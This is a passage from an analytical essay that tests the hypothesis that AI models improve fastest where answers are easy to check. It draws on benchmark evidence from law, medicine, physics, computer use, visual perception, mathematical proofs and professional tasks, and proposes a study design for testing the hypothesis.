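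Vals AI avoided much of the disagreement in its Legal Research Bench by including only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Three attorneys then marked 341 criteria, with 83.4% agreement. (Vals AI describes this as agreement between pairs of attorneys in its table, but as agreement with the majority in its text.) GPT-5.4, the automatic grader, agreed with the majority on 87.4% of the criteria, and Vals AI takes this to mean that it matches or exceeds the human level. Nagl points out that a majority is easier to agree with than one attorney, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If 83.4% is the agreement between pairs, the formula implies that each attorney is right about 91% of the time. A fourth attorney would then match the majority of the other three about 89% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

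The grading format can affect results as much as the lawyers' opinions do. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write each of 30 pieces of legal work at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys scored the versions with rubrics and, separately, chose the better of two versions. Averaged across tasks, the rank correlation between the attorneys' order and the intended order was 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for the pairwise choices, which also took less than half as long.

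Attorneys preferred the intended better version in only 66.9% of single choices. But the study collected 1,530 choices, or about 17 for each pair of versions. If those choices were independent, a majority of 17 would be right more than 90% of the time. The attorneys therefore recovered the right order as a group, even though they often disagreed individually.

Rubrics are still useful despite this result. The three levels came from different prompts, and Nagl notes that these changed every aspect of quality at once, which favors grading by overall impression. Real memos differ in the issues they cover, and a rubric is better than an overall impression for catching a missing issue. But low agreement on a rubric doesn't prove that lawyers lack a shared idea of good work.

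### When an argument can correct the key

Physics tests have wrong answer keys too, but physicists can usually settle who is right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. Each would typically take an expert in the right specialty a day or less. In October 2026, the team reported that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for an average of under $3 each.

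Astra's score had looked lower at first. When the researchers asked the experts about several answers marked wrong, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

An expert who rechecks a calculation can find the exact step that went wrong, and other physicists can confirm the error without trusting the expert or the model. The original answer key therefore limited Astra's score only until someone checked the key. But Chandra and colleagues had asked for problems with verifiable answers. They note that physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and that physicists share some sense of what is interesting but are far from a consensus.

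Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that bad keys and bad graders had seriously understated models' ability. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key said √6P/18, which is the same number. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after physicists reviewed three of the tests:

| Test | Before review | After review | Questions before | Questions after |
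|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The score increase on CMT-Benchmark is the most convincing, because the physicists removed only one question and corrected 29. On HLE-Physics, they removed 86 questions. If the model had failed all 86, removing them would have raised its score to 82% without any change in how its other answers were marked. The HLE-Physics review also covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly failed, so any wrong answer keys that favored the model remained. Even so, flawed tests had made physics look much further behind mathematics than it was.

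Some medical answer keys are just as easy to correct. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) dropped a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key gave the ninth, but the correct answer is the fifth, as any anatomy textbook shows. *Medmarks* (2026) describes how a physician reviewed four popular medical tests and found questions that nobody could answer, including one whose four options were the letters A, B, C and D.

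The test MedCalc-Bench had many wrong answers, even though medical calculations are among the easiest things in medicine to check. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians worked out 50 of the test's problems by hand. The original answers differed from the physicians' by an average of 72.7% on a standard error measure, while recomputed answers differed by 20.1%. Models also scored higher against the physicians' answers than against the original ones, so the wrong answers had understated their skill at medical calculation.

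Other medical disputes are harder to settle. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians, mostly from the UK, answer difficult questions from MedQA, which is based on American exams. When two clinicians disagreed with the answer key, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. A question that specified which country's guidelines to follow would rule out the last possibility.

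In medicine, experts can correct an answer key by argument when they can point to something other experts already accept, such as anatomy, arithmetic, a later biopsy or a large trial. Argument works less well for decisions about one patient, where the evidence doesn't settle the question and doctors weigh the risks differently. In law, a reviewer can show that a memo relied on an overruled case or misread a date in a contract, but not that ten years in prison is right and eight is wrong. A higher court can impose an answer, which gives test writers a usable key, but that answer rests on the court's authority, and the judges it overruled may have reasoned just as well.

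### How much of the lag a ceiling can explain

Disagreement among experts puts a ceiling on a model's test score, but the model can learn to be more accurate than that score shows. Suppose a model learns from nine experts' answers to equivalent cases, where each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If the model followed the majority, it would be right 98% of the time, but a test marked by one expert would score it at only 79%. As with grading errors during training, only random mistakes cancel out, so the model will still learn any mistake that all the experts share.

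A ceiling set by expert disagreement can't explain the lag when reasoning models arrived, because later models scored higher on the same tests. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, by 25 points on HealthBench, and Claude Fable 5 beat o1 by eight points on LegalBench, so o1 still had plenty of room to improve.

How much expert disagreement limits current scores depends on the test. Scores on LegalBench may be close to their ceiling, since some of the remaining questions are ambiguous. The best model on Legal Research Bench scores 55.8%, which is probably not close to the ceiling. The test's automatic grader agreed with the majority of attorneys on whether an answer was fully correct for 86.7% of 45 answers. If it wrongly failed good answers as often as it disagreed with the attorneys overall, a perfect model would score about 87%, and grading errors would explain about 13 of the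 best model's 44 missing points.

Disagreement also doesn't easily explain why models did worst on that test's questions about reconciling several authorities, because the attorneys had agreed on answers to those questions too. The all-or-nothing rule wasn't the reason either, since the rubrics for those questions had slightly fewer criteria than the rest.

Harvey's legal test is more sensitive to grading errors because its rubrics are long. If graders had a 2% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that a perfect memo met, independently of the others, the memo would pass only 30% of the time, barely above the best model's 27%. Errors that cluster in a few tasks would lower the pass rate less. Even so, a small rate of disagreement could account for much of the apparent failure on this test. Lawyers could measure that rate by checking a sample of the criteria that graders marked as failed.

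HealthBench Professional is the hardest to judge because its highest achievable score is unknown. That score must be above the physicians' own, which several models have beaten. If it is near 70%, GPT-6 Astra has almost reached it, and its small gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence about medical progress. If it is near 95%, the small gain reflects slow progress.

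## Results that checkability does not predict

Some results fit the verifiability hypothesis badly, even after allowing for disagreement among experts. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, although a program grades the work. Medical scores more than doubled, although much of medicine is hard to check. A small model trained on chat with a reward model improved at mathematics nearly as much as one trained with an answer check.

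Defenders of the hypothesis can nearly always explain such a result afterwards. The explanation is fair if it uses a condition already in the hypothesis, such as Wei's requirement that checking be fast. If it adds a new cause, the hypothesis may still hold, but it explains less than it did before. And if defenders can add a condition after every failed prediction, no result could refute the hypothesis.

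### Operating a computer

Using a computer through its screen seems well suited to reinforcement learning. In OSWorld, a test of this skill, a model gets an instruction, such as to change a browser setting, and a script then checks whether the setting changed. The hypothesis therefore predicts that computer use will keep up with programming.

In July 2025, it was far behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks by the 50% time horizons that models reached on them. If a model's horizon is h and a task takes a person time t, its chance of success is

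1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (METR also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.) For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a β of about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
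| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | – | about 20 months |

With a β of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon completes half of all 100-minute tasks, while a model with a two-minute horizon, 50 times shorter, completes about 3% of them.

A defender can reply that computer use is checkable but slow. Each attempt needs its own simulated machine and a long series of screenshots, so a developer gets far fewer attempts for the same money. This reply is fair, since Wei's list includes fast checking and Karpathy's includes efficient practice. But Karpathy's essay came out after METR's comparison, so it can't count as a forecast.

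But slow practice should slow progress, and METR found that horizons in computer use were doubling about as fast as those in programming. The 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at four months per doubling. So computer use seemed to have started late and to be improving at the usual speed. The gap counts against a simple link between checkability and skill, but version 1 of the hypothesis is about gains, which were similar by this measure.

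Another explanation is that models are clumsy with a mouse. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. METR doubts that this fully explains the gap, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the main comparison and METR had to assume its β.

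The clicking problem has since largely gone away. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, slightly above the 72.4% that people completed on the original. *TuringSpace* (2026), a November test built from interactive CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep programs out), found no failure in which a click or drag landed in the wrong place. Interaction errors caused only 7.4% of failures, and in those the model had acted too early or skipped a screenshot it needed. Misreading the picture caused 57.1%, most often because the model misjudged depth. GPT-6 Astra still failed 97 of its 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153.

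Most OSWorld tasks take a person only a few minutes, so matching people on them doesn't mean that computer use has caught up on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity but not computer use. It also reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, which favors the hypothesis.

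### Seeing

The trouble with depth in *TuringSpace* is part of a wider pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4, and a program can check it instantly. If checkable answers were enough to make models good at a task, models that can prove famous theorems should not get this question wrong.

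Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

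The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it depends partly on how many questions involved pictures. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, which would tend to fill the test with the kinds of questions those models were bad at. The result about thinking time is harder to dismiss. A model that has misread a picture starts reasoning from a false fact, much as a medical model does when it has stored the wrong drug mechanism, and more reasoning doesn't improve its reading of the picture.

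*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about what is going on in a scene. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 53% were due to errors in visual perception, 41% to failing to infer something the picture only implied, such as a person's intention, and 5% to errors in abstract reasoning. Different companies' models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models made the same kind of mistake. That suggests a weakness in how these models process images, although every company may have neglected the same skill.

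Models seem to be good at some visual tasks and poor at others whose answers are just as easy to check. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about distances and positions after something in a scene has moved. GPT-6 Astra beat people on questions about which object is closer (94.2% to 87.2%) and on questions such as how many objects lie within a given distance (85.6% to 71.3%). The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

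Neither Wei nor Karpathy lists accurate visual perception among the conditions. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that perception is a separate limit, and that checkability determines how fast a model improves once it can see the material. Researchers can test this by replacing pictures with accurate descriptions. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer claim that an easy check is enough, and to defend version 3 they must rule out perception as well as knowledge, data and investment.

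### Two jobs inside OpenAI

Perception can't explain why coding agents' results in software work are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

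If models simply gained more expertise where answers can be checked, the order would probably be reversed. A program can test whether new serving code produces the same outputs as the old code, and can time both. Monitoring a training run takes more judgment, because someone has to decide whether an odd bump in a graph is a real problem.

Task length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The completion rate therefore fell by about 11 points when task length doubled, while the gap between the two kinds of work is 54 points.

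The speed of checking might explain more of it. Serving code has to work on large groups of expensive chips under heavy traffic, and some faults appear only under those conditions. If a realistic test takes hours on hardware that the company would rather use for something else, developers can't run millions of practice attempts. Someone defending the link between checkability and expertise can fairly make this argument, as they can about the slow software tests that limited DeepSeek-R1's training. If the argument is right, agents should do better on serving code that a small, fast test can check fully. OpenAI could look for that pattern in its own records.

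It is also easy to read too much into these figures. OpenAI's 25% counts only tasks that agents finished without human help. Some of the rest may have needed only a hint, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the result as a 75% failure rate. Employees also chose which of their real tasks to delegate. Researchers may give agents routine monitoring but save the hardest assignments for serving code, in which case the difference between the two rates reflects the tasks they delegated more than the agents' skill.

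### Proofs in ordinary language

Natural-language proofs are the opposite problem for the hypothesis. Models improved at them quickly, although no program could mark them reliably. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected the programs to get that good so soon.

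The Olympiad is much harder to mark automatically than the AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A good proof rewrites the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). These are three whole numbers in a row, so one of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. A bad proof shows that the claim holds for n = 1 to 10 and concludes that it always holds. Both proofs end with the statement to be proved, so a program that checked only the last line would give every attempt full marks, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO.

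Someone has to read a proof to check it, and one gap can invalidate it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 40-step proof without a mistake only 45% of the time. Training on final answers doesn't strongly discourage such gaps, since a faulty step can still lead to the right answer.

Developers have said a little about what they did instead. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medalists grade its model's proofs, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's entry. OpenAI's Alexander Wei (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law) wrote when announcing the result that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and that this progress had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind mentioned new reinforcement learning methods and a collection of good worked solutions, but gave few details of the reward.

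The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained one model to grade proofs, using marks from human experts, who gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps and 0 for a broken one. A grader can give the right mark but cite a flaw that doesn't exist, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the flaws the grader reported were real. It then trained a third model to write proofs, rewarding it for high marks from the grader and for judging its own proofs accurately. This third model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

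Google DeepMind scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a method that had a weaker check, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well. In 2024, its system AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, where the check is perfect. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42 and took days on some problems. In 2025, a version of Gemini worked in ordinary English, finished within the contest's four and a half hours and scored 35. But Gemini was also a year newer and a very different kind of model, so nobody can tell from these two scores how much the check mattered.

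Human grading remained important as the problems got harder. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson describes 30 mathematicians meeting at Harvard to grade AI proofs for the First Proof test. Four AI systems together passed seven of the ten problems. OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, a few days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. So models were producing many correct research proofs that no proof checker had yet certified.

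A defender can reply that mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid, and that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a trained grader can stand in for Lean. This is a good reply, but it changes what "checkable" means. If the word covers anything that a fairly reliable model can grade, it also covers a legal memo that a model marks against a rubric, and checkability no longer explains why law should lag behind mathematics. The defender can avoid this problem by saying in advance how reliable a grader has to be, and for how many training steps it has to stay that reliable. Researchers could then measure whether proof graders meet that standard and memo graders fail it, as the defender's argument requires.

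### Proofs and counterexamples

Within mathematics, some results are easier to check than others. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this with a single line:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, while a proof of the conjecture would have to cover infinitely many cases. If checkability drives AI's gains, one might expect AI to be especially good at finding counterexamples, because a program can test millions of candidates without understanding any of them.

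In the available counts, counterexamples make up a smaller share of AI results than of human results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) analyzes open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, a similar share at 21%.

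But this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the difference is small. Among 100 AI results, the difference between a fifth and a quarter is five counterexamples, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the unsolved problems *have* counterexamples. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. Treat the 294 results that weren't counterexamples as proofs of true statements, which is a simplification, and compare two possibilities:

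| If this many of the 4,000 statements were false | False statements refuted | True statements proved |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 1,200 | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The model was more than twice as good at refuting as at proving in the first case and better at proving in the second, but the same 21% is consistent with both. Famous conjectures may also have few easy counterexamples left, since people have been running computer searches on them for decades and have already found the ones that a simple search can find.

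Not every counterexample is easy to check, either. Francisco Santos's 2010 counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, has 43 dimensions, and verifying it required a theorem as well as a computation. A general proof written in Lean, however, is as checkable as any counterexample. A defender of the hypothesis can point this out without changing the hypothesis, so the count hardly tests it.

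### Four professions on one test

Differences in tests, graders and scoring rules usually weaken comparisons between professions. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem. Its test, APEX, has 100 hidden tasks in each of four fields: investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. Professionals wrote every task and its rubric, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded all the answers. Scores are the average share of criteria met, so long rubrics don't lower scores as they would if an answer had to meet every criterion.

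Investment banking is the most numerical of the four jobs and its answers look the easiest to check, so if models do better on checkable work, they should do best in banking. In one sample task, the model receives a financial plan for buying a European wholesaler of heating and cooling supplies and must calculate the investors' returns if they sell in 2028 or in 2029. All ten criteria are numerical. One requires a return of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

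It came last. The table gives scores for ten models from late November 2025.

| Job | Best score (%) | Average of ten models (%) | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77.9 | 71.5 | 14.0 |
| Medicine | 65.5 | 60.3 | 18.4 |
| Management consulting | 64.0 | 57.1 | 14.7 |
| Investment banking | 63.0 | 53.4 | 12.2 |

Every model scored highest in law, and nine of the ten scored lowest in banking. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro, scored slightly lower in medicine than in banking. The number of criteria doesn't explain the order, since banking had the fewest.

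Errors in numerical work carry forward, which probably explains some of it. In the sample task, the prompt specifies that payroll will grow by 7% a year instead of 5%. A model that overlooks this will get the profits wrong, and then most or all of the ten answers, whereas a lawyer's memo that misses one issue can still earn the points for the others. Bencheck and colleagues also converted spreadsheets to text before giving them to the models, which is not how bankers usually see them. The banking tasks may also be harder, since experts in four professions wouldn't necessarily choose equally difficult ones.

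All these explanations concern the level of a score, and the hypothesis is about *gains*. APEX includes older and newer models from the same companies, which gives a rough idea of those:

| From → to | Banking | Law | Consulting | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | +13.2 | +12.2 | +9.0 | +12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | +8.9 | 0.0 | +5.1 | +5.8 |
| o3 → GPT-5 | +3.6 | +2.4 | +4.1 | +4.0 |
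| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | −17.0 | −0.5 | −11.2 | −1.5 |

Banking gained the most in the first two comparisons, which fits version 1 of the hypothesis. Law started higher and had less room to improve, but it was still far below 100%. GPT-5.1 then lost 17 points in banking and almost nothing in law, so comparing o3 with GPT-5.1 shows a decline in banking. The four comparisons disagree too much to settle the question. They do show that a defender of the hypothesis has a good answer to the low banking scores, but that answer depends on which models one compares.

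OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers many more jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

GDPval compares models with human experts in 44 occupations, but the published results are too noisy to rank those occupations reliably and see whether models do best at checkable work. The comparison used 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so one task's result can move an occupation's score by 20 points. Two professionals comparing the same two pieces of work agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with a professional 66% of the time. If the professionals' mistakes were independent, 71% agreement would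 mean that each picked the better piece of work about 82% of the time, so even a model that beat the human expert on every task would win only about 82% of single comparisons. The overall result can still be reliable because it averages over all the tasks.

### How the hypothesis could fail

People who think checkability predicts expertise can explain away most of these cases, because nobody had rated how checkable each task was beforehand. Legal work, for example, seems uncheckable until models do well on it, and then people can argue that it was checkable because a rubric can list the clauses a memo must mention. To prevent this, researchers would have to rate checkability before they look at any scores.

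Researchers could start with 20 kinds of work, including some with no popular benchmark. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so a sample of existing benchmarks would leave out the work on which models should lag if the hypothesis is right. People who don't know the models' results would then rate each kind of work on Wei's conditions. Where possible, they would use measurements of how long a check takes, how much it costs, how often two qualified graders agree, and how often graders pass a wrong answer.

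Next, the researchers would measure how much models improved over a fixed period, with blinded experts as the judges, and fit an equation such as

gain = a + b × checkability + c × training effort + d × reliance on vision

Here b is the extra gain associated with more checkable work when effort and vision are equal. Gains should be measured in log odds or a similar unit so that fields with scores near 100% don't look stagnant. With 20 kinds of work, a strong relationship (a rank correlation of 0.6) would be statistically significant by the usual standard about four times in five.

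Data on training effort is the hardest to get, because companies rarely publish how many practice attempts they ran in each field. Controlling for effort removes any effect that checkability has by attracting investment, so the equation that includes effort tests version 2, that checkable fields gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The equation without effort tests version 1.

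Vision is easier to control for. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), researchers gave models verified written descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed before, which shows that they had misread those diagrams. The problems they still failed pointed to weak reasoning. The study didn't include the leading models, but the method would work for them too. Researchers could control for stored knowledge in a similar way by giving every model the same search tool.

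An estimate of b that was close to zero or negative, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a useful effect, would be strong evidence against Version 2. Testing Version 3 would require a much longer run of Yin and colleagues' comparison, with a large model and several million attempts per copy. If the copy trained with a fallible grader kept improving for as long as the one trained with a perfect check, and did equally well on new problems at the end, checkability would not be the cause of the gains.
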